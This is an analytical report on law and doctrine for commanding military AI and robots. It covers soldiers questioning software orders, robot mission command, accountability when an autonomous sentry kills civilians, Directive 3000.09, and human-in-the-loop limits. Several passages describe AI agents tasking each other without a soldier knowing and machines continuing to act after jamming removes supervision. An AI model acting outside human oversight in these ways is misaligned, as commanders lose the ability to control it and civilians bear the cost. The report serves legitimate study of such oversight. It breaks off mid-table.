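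Software makes illegal orders harder to recognise. Suppose the lieutenant adopts the software's suggestion and orders the squad to cross the ridge and fire on a mortar team in the farmhouse. That order looks lawful, but if the software has mistaken a family for a mortar team, the private firing the rifle will never see the data that contains the error. The private probably keeps the defence of superior orders, unless something at the farmhouse reveals the mistake, such as washing on a line and a child at the window.

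This is why Walker-Munro wants people to check a system's output before anyone issues the order, for example by comparing it with observations from the ground, aircraft or satellites. The soldiers who receive the order have a smaller role. They need to be aware that an order could be unlawful, especially where autonomous systems are involved, and be willing to ask. If an order is ambiguous, they should seek clarification and, if none comes, act within the law of armed conflict. How much questioning the law expects depends on the soldier's rank and experience and on whether there is an emergency. The doubt must also be about facts. On Walker-Munro's account, a soldier who accepts the facts but finds the order immoral has no duty to disobey it.

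Soldiers don't need to understand the software in depth to question its recommendations. Walker-Munro points out that airline passengers trust an autopilot they could not explain, because it has proved reliable. Training soldiers in how a system reaches its recommendations would still help them judge when to trust it, and a good record does not guarantee that the next recommendation will be right. The duty to query applies to more than shooting. A bad recommendation in a rescue could leave civilians to drown in a flooded river, and soldiers may have more time to question it than they would in a firefight.

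The duty to disobey unlawful orders gives soldiers little protection against most of the mistakes routing software is likely to make. Walker-Munro distinguishes an unlawful order from a merely negligent one that exposes soldiers to high risk. If the lieutenant taps a route across thin ice without checking it, the sergeant can object and ask for another, but the order is probably still lawful, and the squad must obey lawful orders, even poor ones.

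When the instruction comes from a machine, the soldier's position may be worse still. The superior orders defence in the International Criminal Court's statute applies to an order "of a Government or of a superior, whether military or civilian", and the Australian defence also depends on obedience to an order. Suppose the screens mark the farmhouse as hostile, no person has seen or authorised the marking, and a private fires. The private cannot point to a superior who gave the order. An honest mistake about who was in the house could still be a defence, but the private would have to explain why it was sensible to believe the screen. On this reading, the law does not require soldiers to obey software, and those who do so lack the legal protection that normally comes with obeying an order.

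### Commanding robots by intent

The law of orders hardly applies when a person gives a robot a task, because the robot takes on no duty to obey. Armies argue instead about how loosely a commander can define that task.

Most Western armies say they practise mission command, which dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army. It depends on the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". If a lieutenant's intent is to get supplies by noon without a fight, a sergeant who finds the road mined goes round without waiting for permission. War on the Rocks traces the American revival of mission command after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control was too slow to keep up with events.

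Commanding robots in the same way would be convenient, because someone who has to steer a vehicle through every ditch can do little else. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes an earlier programme, Command of Robotic Systems, that tried to bring robots into the cycle of "intent, trust and understanding" so that operating them would not take up most of soldiers' attention.

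Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, doubted that a doctrine built around human subordinates would work well for machines. As AUSA summarises the paper, one of its key questions is whether anyone could fully trust machines with decisions that people used to make, and Bunker called for "a full-on review" of how the doctrine would apply to them. The worry about trust is easiest to see when an order doesn't cover the situation. A sergeant told to secure a bridge that the battalion needs to cross tomorrow knows not to blow it up, even if the order doesn't say so. The sergeant has trained with the unit, knows the lieutenant and will have to face both afterwards, whereas a robot has only what its designers and operator managed to put into it.

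Others are more optimistic. In a March 2026 white paper, Lieutenant Colonel Chaney urged mission-based command of robots. The following month, Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) revisited Bunker's assessment of which principles of mission command machines could meet, in a paper that shares the title *Meaningful Human Command* with Devitt's. They changed Bunker's answers for commander's intent and mission orders from "yes and no" to "yes". They argue that as robots become more autonomous, the human role shifts from control towards command, and that rules that assume close control will limit what people and robots can do together.

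The change is plausible for intent and orders, because current language models routinely handle the loosely worded instructions that software struggled with in 2020. Trust is harder, because Australian doctrine treats it as mutual between commander and subordinate, and a robot's reliable performance justifies only the commander's trust in the robot. An army can still give a robot a purpose instead of a list of steps, provided that nobody mistakes the robot for a subordinate who shares the purpose. Bunker's objection is strongest for missions where success depends on things the commander did not think to mention, and much weaker for moving ammunition.

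### Two products from autumn 2026

Rivet makes smart glasses for soldiers and has delivered its first 70 prototypes to the U.S. Army. Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) reports that the company's longer-term plan is for a soldier to command an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, which would then control robots and drones. The soldier would use "common language, not command language". Chief executive Dave Marra gives the example of telling a drone that there is a target over a hill and asking it to circle there and send back video.

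In that example, the soldier decides that the hill is worth a look, names the task and judges what the video shows, while the machines work out how to fly there. But Marra also wants to reach the point "where an agent and a robot can task each other". A scout drone with a low battery might request a replacement from the agent, which might send one without the soldier knowing. That raises no question about lawful orders as long as only machines are involved, but it would if the chain of tasks ended with a person, such as a private told by the agent to recover a stuck robot. Unless a human had approved that instruction or set limits that covered it, the private would have received an instruction that no human had seen.

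Anduril, which holds the other contract in the same Army programme, plans something similar. According to the Ukrainian news report *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude* (РБК-Україна), a soldier wearing Anduril's headset could ask in ordinary words for a wounded comrade to be evacuated, and models from Google, Meta and Anthropic would translate the request into commands for machines. The report puts mass production no earlier than 2028.

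Velocity Explorations was one of the five winners of the Army's humanoid competition, which ended with demonstrations at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026. Terrill describes its software as listening to soldiers' radio traffic, building a picture of the battlespace and determining how the robot should act. According to Kent's official account of the competition, the software draws on both command intent and "trusted information."

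People still supply the intent under this arrangement, and presumably they decide which information counts as trusted. But they may lose a clear moment at which they task the machine. Rivet's soldier speaks to the agent and expects it to act, whereas a sergeant who says over the radio that the east road looks clear may only be passing on news. If a robot then sets off down the east road, it is hard to say whether the sergeant sent it. The robot could repeat its task back and wait for a yes, as radio operators do with important messages, but this would take up some of the time that the software was meant to save.

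### Writing the delegation into the machine

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a technical way to track whose authority a machine is using. The architecture covers all kinds of AI agents, in companies as well as armies, and its military part builds on Australian defence policy. Under that policy, each function that uses AI must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, officers must document each delegation, and nobody can transfer accountability to a technology.

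The army would first enter each autonomous system in a legal registry, with the defence organisation as the legal person responsible for it. A digital document tied to the system would name the Accountable Officer and state how much authority the officer had delegated. A delegate generally needs permission under the law to delegate further. Each further delegation would produce a digital credential with a "permission ceiling", so that authority could only shrink as it passed down. This would also apply when one machine directs others, so a controlling program that created helpers could give them no more authority than it had. Before the system acted, a checking program would test the act against the rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander.

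The mission plan would become part of these rules. A planner would write it in the usual format for an operation order and attach a rule that a computer can apply to a paragraph of the plan. The rule would state a condition, an act that it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The system would record the approving officer as the person who set the plan's scope. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rescue drone that loses its radio link in the mountains. An onboard chip keeps applying the rules and blocks any manoeuvre outside them. The drone's authority lapses when it reaches the limits in the plan, whether or not anyone can contact it. If a commander cancels the mission while the link is down, the cancellation takes effect when the link returns.

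For the squad on the ridge, this would prevent the software from exceeding the lieutenant's limits. It could not send a route west of the river, and it would stop sending routes altogether at noon, even if the enemy had jammed every radio. A record would show which officer authorized each change. The record would help a court determine who gave an order, and if the screen displayed the officer's name, it would also help a soldier who doubts what the screen shows.

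Limits set by a river or a clock time are easy to write as rules. Blycha and colleagues also want to encode the commander's intent. This is in tension with mission command, where intent is useful mainly because it covers events the commander did not foresee, while a rule with a fixed condition covers only events that someone anticipated. The machine could refer other events to a commander until the link failed, which is when a human subordinate would fall back on intent.

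The architecture is also still a design. Blycha and colleagues plan to compare versions of it in simulations, and they have left its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. Even a perfect version would not give the machine a rank. Its credential would prove that an officer had authorised the software to choose routes, but the squad would have to follow those routes only if an officer had also told the squad to.

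## Who is responsible when a robot does something unlawful?

Suppose an army posts an armed robot on a supply road behind the front. The robot picks out vehicles that look like enemy raiders and fires on them without waiting for approval. A captain chose the stretch of road and ordered the robot switched on for three days. A corporal watches the camera feeds of this robot and two others, and can stop any of them with a button. On the second afternoon the robot fires on a car and kills a couple driving to a pharmacy.

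The deaths alone do not show that anyone broke the law. IHL forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks that make no distinction between civilians and military targets. It also requires feasible precautions, but it does not forbid every mistake. *Command Responsibility* gives the example of a satellite-guided bomb that hits a civilian building because of a guidance fault. A commander and pilot who reasonably relied on a well-tested bomb have probably not violated IHL. To convict anyone over the car, a prosecutor would usually have to prove what that person knew or wanted.

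### Command responsibility, step by step

The obvious approach is to charge the captain under the doctrine of command responsibility. It makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The main treaty texts are *Article 86* (1977) of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In *Command responsibility and failure to act*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also treats the rule as customary law in every kind of armed conflict.

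Imagine for a moment that soldiers guard the road instead of a robot. They have begun shooting at cars for sport, and a prosecutor charges their captain, who never fired a shot. The prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. The captain was the soldiers' superior. Formal rank is not essential, because Article 28 also covers anyone "effectively acting as a military commander".
2. The captain had effective control, meaning the practical ability to stop the soldiers or have them punished. A captain whose troops had mutinied might not.
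3. The captain knew about the shootings, or should have known.
4. The captain failed to act. Under the Rome Statute, a commander must take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes, or pass the matter to the authorities for investigation.

How much the captain must have known depends on the court. Under Article 86, a superior who did not know of an offence can be liable only if they had information that should have led them to that conclusion. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for liability when they interpreted a similar rule in the *Blaškić* case. They required information that put the superior on notice of offences, and knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. The ICC's test for military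 commanders is deliberately broader and also covers a commander who "should have known".

Lawyers also disagree about whether the captain's failure must have caused the shootings. Article 28 concerns crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control, yet a captain who merely fails to punish a crime cannot have caused it. A comment on the ICC Forum about the appeal of the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba argues that Article 28 requires no causal link.

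With the robot back on the road, the prosecutor has difficulty from the start, because Article 86 concerns a breach "committed by a subordinate" and Article 28 concerns crimes committed by a commander's forces. Even if a court counted the robot among the captain's forces, it would still have to find that a crime had occurred. The ICC can try only natural persons, and its crimes normally require intent and knowledge. An essay from Rethinking SLIC points out that command responsibility depends on an underlying crime, which a robot without a guilty mind may be unable to commit. The duty to punish also makes no sense here, since scrapping one robot would not deter the others.

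In *Command Responsibility*, the U.S. Army lawyer Matthew Miller is more optimistic. He argues that a commander who fails to take necessary measures against a weapon's inappropriate use of force may be criminally liable, and cites Article 86. His argument is persuasive about what commanders ought to do, but it is a weaker basis for a criminal charge because it treats a weapon as a subordinate. Defence lawyers would point to the Rome Statute's rule that judges must construe crimes strictly and give the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

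The doctrine still applies when a person commits a crime with a robot. If the corporal had taken manual control of the gun and shot at the car for fun, and the captain had known about the corporal's habits, the case would be the same as if the corporal had used a rifle.

### Charging someone with the attack itself

The prosecutor could instead charge the captain with making an unlawful attack. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under Article 30, the captain must have meant to cause the result or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC interpreted this in the *Katanga* case to mean that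 foreseeing that the result might occur and accepting the risk is not enough.

Additional Protocol I makes certain "wilful" attacks grave breaches, which states must prosecute. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Marta Bo (2022), explains that lawyers have read "wilful" to include recklessness. A national court applying that standard might therefore convict a reckless captain whom the ICC would acquit.

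The charge also has to fit what the robot did. If a robot confuses cars with raiders, the likely violation is an indiscriminate attack, because the robot is failing to distinguish. Neither treaty has a separate war crime for indiscriminate attacks that break the rule of distinction. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have both treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, but that crime involves choosing civilians as the target, and the captain chose raiders. The shooting may not even count as the captain's act. The lawyer Paola Gaeta, whose work Bo cites, doubts that a prohibited attack caused by a system's failure is the act of its user or commander.

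To be guilty, the corporal must have the same guilty mind as the captain. The corporal's case is harder because the corporal did nothing, and the treaties describe these crimes as actions, such as "launching" an attack. Most national laws treat a failure to act as equivalent to an action if the person had a duty to act, and Article 86 requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no equivalent clause. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means.

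If a court accepts that an omission can be enough, the prosecutor can argue that IHL required the corporal to suspend an attack that was going wrong. The corporal must also have been able to suspend it. If the car was on the screen for two seconds while the corporal was checking another robot, the case probably fails. If the corporal saw a child seat in the back and thought "it might be civilian, but leave it", that is recklessness, which could be enough under the Protocol but probably not at the ICC.

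The engineers who trained the software and the officials who approved it are further removed from the deaths. Under the Rome Statute, a person who supplies the means for a crime is liable as an accomplice only if the purpose was to facilitate the crime. An engineer who wanted to build a reliable guard robot did not have that purpose, even if the work was sloppy. Gaeta suggests that officials could be criminally responsible for a serious failure in the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons, if that duty binds individuals as well as states. In either case, the prosecutor would have to trace the deaths back through months of other people's decisions. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, warns that some opaque AI methods may make it impossible to establish causation at all.

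The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Malik and colleagues, writing about autonomous cyber weapons, rely on Article 4 of the international articles on state responsibility, which treats the conduct of a state organ as the conduct of the state. An army is a state organ, so the shooting can be attributed to the state whether a soldier or a robot fired, without proof of a guilty mind. The couple's family would still have to show that the attack breached IHL and was not just a reasonable mistake. They would also need access to military records and a court with jurisdiction. A finding against the state might bring compensation, but it would not send anyone to prison. The law professor Rebecca Crootof accepts that limit in her proposal for "war torts", which would hold states responsible for harm when individuals cannot be.

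### What the captain knew about the error rate

Suppose 40 civilian cars use the supply road each day, so 120 pass during the three-day posting. The error rate is the share of civilian cars that the robot mistakes for raiders and fires on. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shooting rises quickly with the error rate.

| Error rate the captain knew | Chance of at least one wrongful shooting | Likely position at the ICC |
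|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | No crime |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | Probably no crime |
| 1 in 50 | 91% | Uncertain |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | Strong evidence of intent |

The last column is a prediction. According to Bo, as of May 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

At 1 in 100,000, the captain is in much the same position as the commander who relied on the guided bomb. At 1 in 1,000, the captain knowingly ran an 11% risk of killing civilians. The ICC would probably not call that intent. A court that accepted recklessness as enough for guilt might convict, especially if the captain could easily have closed the road to civilian traffic. By not closing it, the captain may also have breached the duty to take precautions, but neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute makes that breach a crime in itself.

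At 1 in 10, the captain must have been aware that the robot would shoot civilians in the ordinary course of events. The defence could still argue that the robot was there to attack raiders. The prosecutor might then turn to the crime of causing excessive harm, and would have to show the captain knew the expected deaths were clearly out of proportion to the value of stopping a few raiders. At 1 in 50, the two sides would argue about whether 91% is close enough to certainty, and there is no numerical threshold in the statute.

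Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10 but the captain never opened the test report. Article 30 depends on what the captain actually knew, so ignorance is a defence. The "should have known" standard would cover this captain, but it is part of command responsibility, which requires a crime by a human subordinate. The careless captain is therefore less likely to be convicted at the ICC than one who read the report and took the risk. National military law can partly correct this. An American captain could be charged with dereliction of duty, although that charge punishes the neglect rather than the killing.

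If brigade headquarters had given the captain a false figure, the analysis in *Command Responsibility* would turn to the captain's superiors. A superior might face discipline for failing to train subordinates in what the weapon could do. The captain might still be liable if there were clear reasons to doubt the figure.

The captain's legal position changes again if the captain leaves the robot running after the first shooting. Michael Meier, a U.S. Army law of war adviser whom Miller interviewed, says that the first accident may not be a violation, but that a commander who lets accidents continue will struggle to call them unforeseeable. If the robot's tested error rate was 1 in 1,000, one shooting in two days is bad luck, but if it was 1 in 100,000, the shooting strongly suggests that the figure is wrong for this road. Bo notes that testers derive accuracy rates from a sample of data, so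 the rates may not predict how a system behaves in new circumstances.

The danger a robot poses to civilians depends as much on how many of them it encounters as on its error rate. Corn makes this point about the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships against missiles. The gun has no real ability to tell civilians from enemies, but a civilian is very unlikely to approach a warship the way a missile does. Similarly, even a robot with an error rate of 1 in 10 would pose little danger to civilians on a road they cannot enter.

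### The responsibility gap

At the low error rates, two people die and there may be nobody to convict. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does if nobody can predict its behaviour. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. Fatalists think the gap is impossible to close, while deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it.

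*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four gaps in responsibility, all of which could occur in the supply road case. There may be nobody to blame for the deaths. The captain may be unable to explain why the robot fired. The army may give the family and the public no explanation. And before the shooting, perhaps nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. A conviction would close only the gap in blame. An investigation could help provide the explanations, even if no trial followed.

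One reply to the gap is that a human always decides to deploy the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can be morally to blame when it kills the wrong person, because activating it was a choice. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody was in control. The captain did not have to put a robot on that road, and deserves blame for running an 11% risk of killing civilians if there was a safer way to guard the road. But the decision to activate the robot does not show what the captain knew, and criminal courts need proof of that. Malik and colleagues similarly conclude that moving responsibility back to the decision to authorise a weapon works for states but does not establish an individual's guilty mind.

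Blycha and colleagues report that parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, have affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle rules out holding the robot responsible for an unlawful act, but it does not establish which person is responsible.

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues instead that autonomy is a problem only if it widens the existing gap in responsibility, since a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime either. Heller expects these weapons to misidentify targets less often than people do. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but thinks states should narrow it instead of treating it as inevitable. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error rates, because statistics on human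 targeting errors are lacking and the two kinds of error affect each other. Heller is right that deaths without a culprit are nothing new in war, but that does not mean an army should be allowed to use a robot whose mistakes it cannot explain.

There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automation had taken over much of the flying but the pilot was still held responsible. On the supply road, the corporal with three screens is the most exposed to this kind of blame. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose spreading accountability across designers, mission commanders and field supervisors, and keeping an auditable record of what the system and its operators did. The record is the more useful proposal, because without it the people who share accountability can easily end up blaming each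 other.

### Settling responsibility before the robot moves

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller turns the idea that meaningful human control is whatever responsible command needs into three requirements for a weapon's design. Commanders must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

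Miller gives the example of an autonomous anti-tank weapon on a road that runs through towns. If it misidentifies targets slightly more often than a human would, the commander can confine it to stretches far from the towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks. Closer to the towns, the commander may also need to mark areas where it cannot fire, or have a person supervise it. If jamming could cut off that supervision, the commander has to decide in advance whether the weapon then keeps attacking or stops.

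After an unexpected attack, the army must investigate, probably at a high level where it has the necessary experts. Miller concludes that if nobody can work out why the software acted as it did, commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This demanding requirement is the strongest part of the proposal. Miller's claim that an error is unforeseeable only the first time is weaker. A robot might mistake a white car for a raider in June and a tractor for one in July for unrelated reasons, so the people who investigated the first error would not necessarily have foreseen the second.

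Devitt's advance control directive would put much of this in a document that a commander signs before deployment. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, who would use simulations to slow down fast machine decisions, or speed up slow ones, until people could follow them. The directive would describe the robot and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and its permitted missions. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and specify what the robot must record. The commander who signs would need detailed knowledge of the system, while more senior commanders would need to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for deployment.

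In the supply-road case, a signed directive that stated the error rate would make it very hard for the captain to claim ignorance, but knowing about an 11% risk would not amount to intent. Devitt also accepts that a signature can mean little, because a commander who received only part of the relevant information would not be morally responsible for the result. Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that advance care directives, the medical model, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter because conditions near the end of life change so quickly. Devitt answers that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions and that its side of the agreement will not change. That addresses changes in the robot but not changes in conditions on the road, such as refugees starting to use it.

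The Australian proposal, from a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, concerns a commander who must decide whether to approve a target recommended by software. The article opens with a scene in which an ally's system recommends a target at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard applies to that commander.

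The article asks the defence department to publish a matrix of standards that vary with the stage of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI. It also wants a legal review to be repeated when a model changes, and training for officers on AI-derived targets. In the meantime, units could try five procedures:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
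- The team flags doubtful data. A flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must document and review.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five fixed questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- The unit reviews each strike afterwards and records the model and the checks it made.

The article deliberately leaves the cells of the matrix empty, so it proposes where to write the standard but doesn't supply one. A court could still judge a commander against the procedures, but the captain on the supply road has none to follow. Most of the procedures need a human decision before each shot, and a robot that fires by itself leaves no time for a call and response. Repeating the legal review would help even with such a robot. If the manufacturer updated its software the night before the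 posting, the captain's error rate would apply only to the old version.

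## What does keeping a human in the loop require in practice?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may describe how American forces work today, but the directive does not require it.

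A weapon that picks its own targets and fires without approval can still satisfy the directive if people exercised enough judgment when they designed it, decided where to send it and switched it on. How much judgment is enough depends on the weapon and the job. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary on the American position, gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy threat, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city.

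The commentary adds that operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon. The directive is slightly less demanding. It requires clear procedures for switching functions off and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require anyone to be watching when the weapon fires.

### Definitions, reviews and exemptions

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, and time the shot. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

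*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a U.S. Army War College monograph, describes older weapons on both sides of the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. In Iraq in 2003, the Army fired artillery shells that each released two submunitions. Each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and struck a vehicle inside it. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous because gunners had chosen the enemy formation, although no person chose the particular vehicle. A Tomahawk anti-ship missile from the 1980s was autonomous by today's definition, because it flew to the area where an enemy ship might be and then searched for one with its radar.

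A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks; a model of tank is too general. An operator who marks four soldiers on a screen has therefore selected a target group, but one who tells a robot to shoot anyone carrying a rifle has described a class and left the selection to the robot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and wants the department to update its definitions without starting again.

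Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within set limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers then check that the weapon has been tested realistically against an enemy who interferes, that operators are trained, that the legal review is finished, and that there is a system for monitoring the weapon in use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings restarts the reviews.

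The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by hitting materiel such as missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by hitting materiel;
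- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming it.

None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, so a ground robot that chooses which soldiers to shoot needs both reviews unless the deputy secretary of defense waives them for urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirement for human judgment. The directive does not cover unarmed robots or mines.

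Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through one, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the process, with a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes, but added no major new limits.

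KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The answers suggest that monitoring is harder to organise than to promise, but they do not show a breach of Directive 3000.09, because the survey concerned a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the memo's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

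### The revision due in September 2026

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put in early September. By early December there was no public report of a new directive, so the 2023 version is the latest known text. The department could have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did in April when it changed its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg revealed that change two months later.

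According to NDTV, that doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", unlike today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

The presidential memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. The new directive must ensure that AI systems respect that chain. This definition is closer than the 2023 directive to a statement that command runs through people, but it applies only to that memorandum and does not regulate orders to soldiers.

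Congress may also set a standard. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The main practical effect of a statute would be that the department could no longer drop the standard by rewriting its own directive.

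### One engagement at a footbridge

Suppose an American captain wants to stop enemy infantry from crossing a footbridge at night. The captain's unit hides a tracked robot with a thermal camera and a machine gun 300 metres from the bridge. An operator in a cellar two kilometres back is connected to the robot by radio. The robot finds and tracks people, but the operator must select each target and approve the shot. The robot is semi-autonomous under the directive, or in everyday terms, it has a human in the loop.

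| Step | What the people involved know | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| The captain approves the mission | Who has been using the bridge, and how the robot did in tests | Everything |
| The operator activates the gun | What the camera shows, and whether the radio and gun work | Everything, by switching the gun off |
| The robot flags a figure on the bridge | A warm shape and the software's label for it | The shot, by refusing approval |
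| The operator selects the figure and approves | A picture that may be a second old | The shot, if a stop command arrives in time |
| The robot fires | Whatever the video still shows | Later rounds, but not those already in the air |

A good time limit can prevent a mistake that the operator would miss even when watching carefully. The captain knows a good deal about the bridge but nothing about the person the robot will shoot, while the operator can see that person but knows little about the bridge. If villagers cross at dawn to fetch water, the captain can learn this the evening before and end the mission at 4:00. The operator, seeing a warm shape carrying something long, might not work out that it is a villager going for water.

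A human in the loop cannot stop the gun in time if an enemy soldier drops his rifle just after the operator approves the shot. Suppose the radio takes one second in each direction. The gun starts firing when the approval arrives, one second after the operator sent it. At about the same moment, the operator sees the rifle fall. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the stop command takes another second to reach the robot, and a gun that fires ten rounds a second will have fired about ten by then.

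The delay matters even more with a human on the loop. If the robot signals that it will fire in three seconds unless someone stops it, the two-second radio delay leaves the operator one second to look, decide and press the button. Air defence crews already face a similar problem. Deveraux describes missile defence systems that, in certain modes, fire without approval, though a person can override them. He quotes the AI analysts Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, who argue that such speed will often make human intervention impossible.

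The captain also should not count on the manufacturer to stop the robot, because the White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on.

### When the radio link fails

If the enemy jams the radio, a robot that needs an operator's approval for every target cannot fire at new ones. A target that the operator approved just before the jamming began is more awkward, because the robot still has permission to fire and nobody can withdraw it.

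Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. If the radio link is down, it can only end the engagement. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. If the captain intended approved shots to go ahead within five seconds, with or without a link, the robot may take the shot. An army that wants the robot to stop firing whenever it loses the link has to build that in.

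In Deveraux's stricter description of the requirement, the weapon must self-destruct or return to base if it needs new guidance and cannot get it. The text requires it only to end the engagement, so the robot at the bridge could stay where it is with its gun off and keep recording until the link comes back.

The army could instead let the robot choose targets by itself whenever the link fails. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, so the robot would count as an autonomous weapon even while the link works, and it would need both senior reviews. The enemy could also end human supervision by jamming the link. But if the robot stops firing when it loses the link, jamming would keep it from defending the bridge.

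The risk of losing the radio link to a robot is probably the strongest military argument for autonomous weapons, because the enemy will try hardest to cut that link when the army most needs the robot's gun. Whether this justifies autonomy depends on what else the army can do. At a fixed post, such as a bridge, soldiers could run a cable to the robot or cover the bridge with a rifle team, but neither option is available for a robot deep in enemy territory.

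### An operator's hour

The operator in the cellar has so far had only one robot to watch. Armies want one person to manage several, even though just one gun robot, such as DevDroid's, can keep two people busy.

Suppose an operator oversees six robots, each sending four firing requests an hour, and spends 90 seconds on each request. That makes 24 requests and 36 minutes of work an hour. At eight requests per robot, the work would take 72 minutes an hour, which is impossible.

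If requests arrive at random, a queue forms well before the operator's hour is full, because some requests come in while the operator is still busy with another. The table gives the average wait before the operator starts looking at a request, calculated with the standard formula for a single queue with a fixed handling time.

| Requests per robot per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before review |
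|---|---|---|
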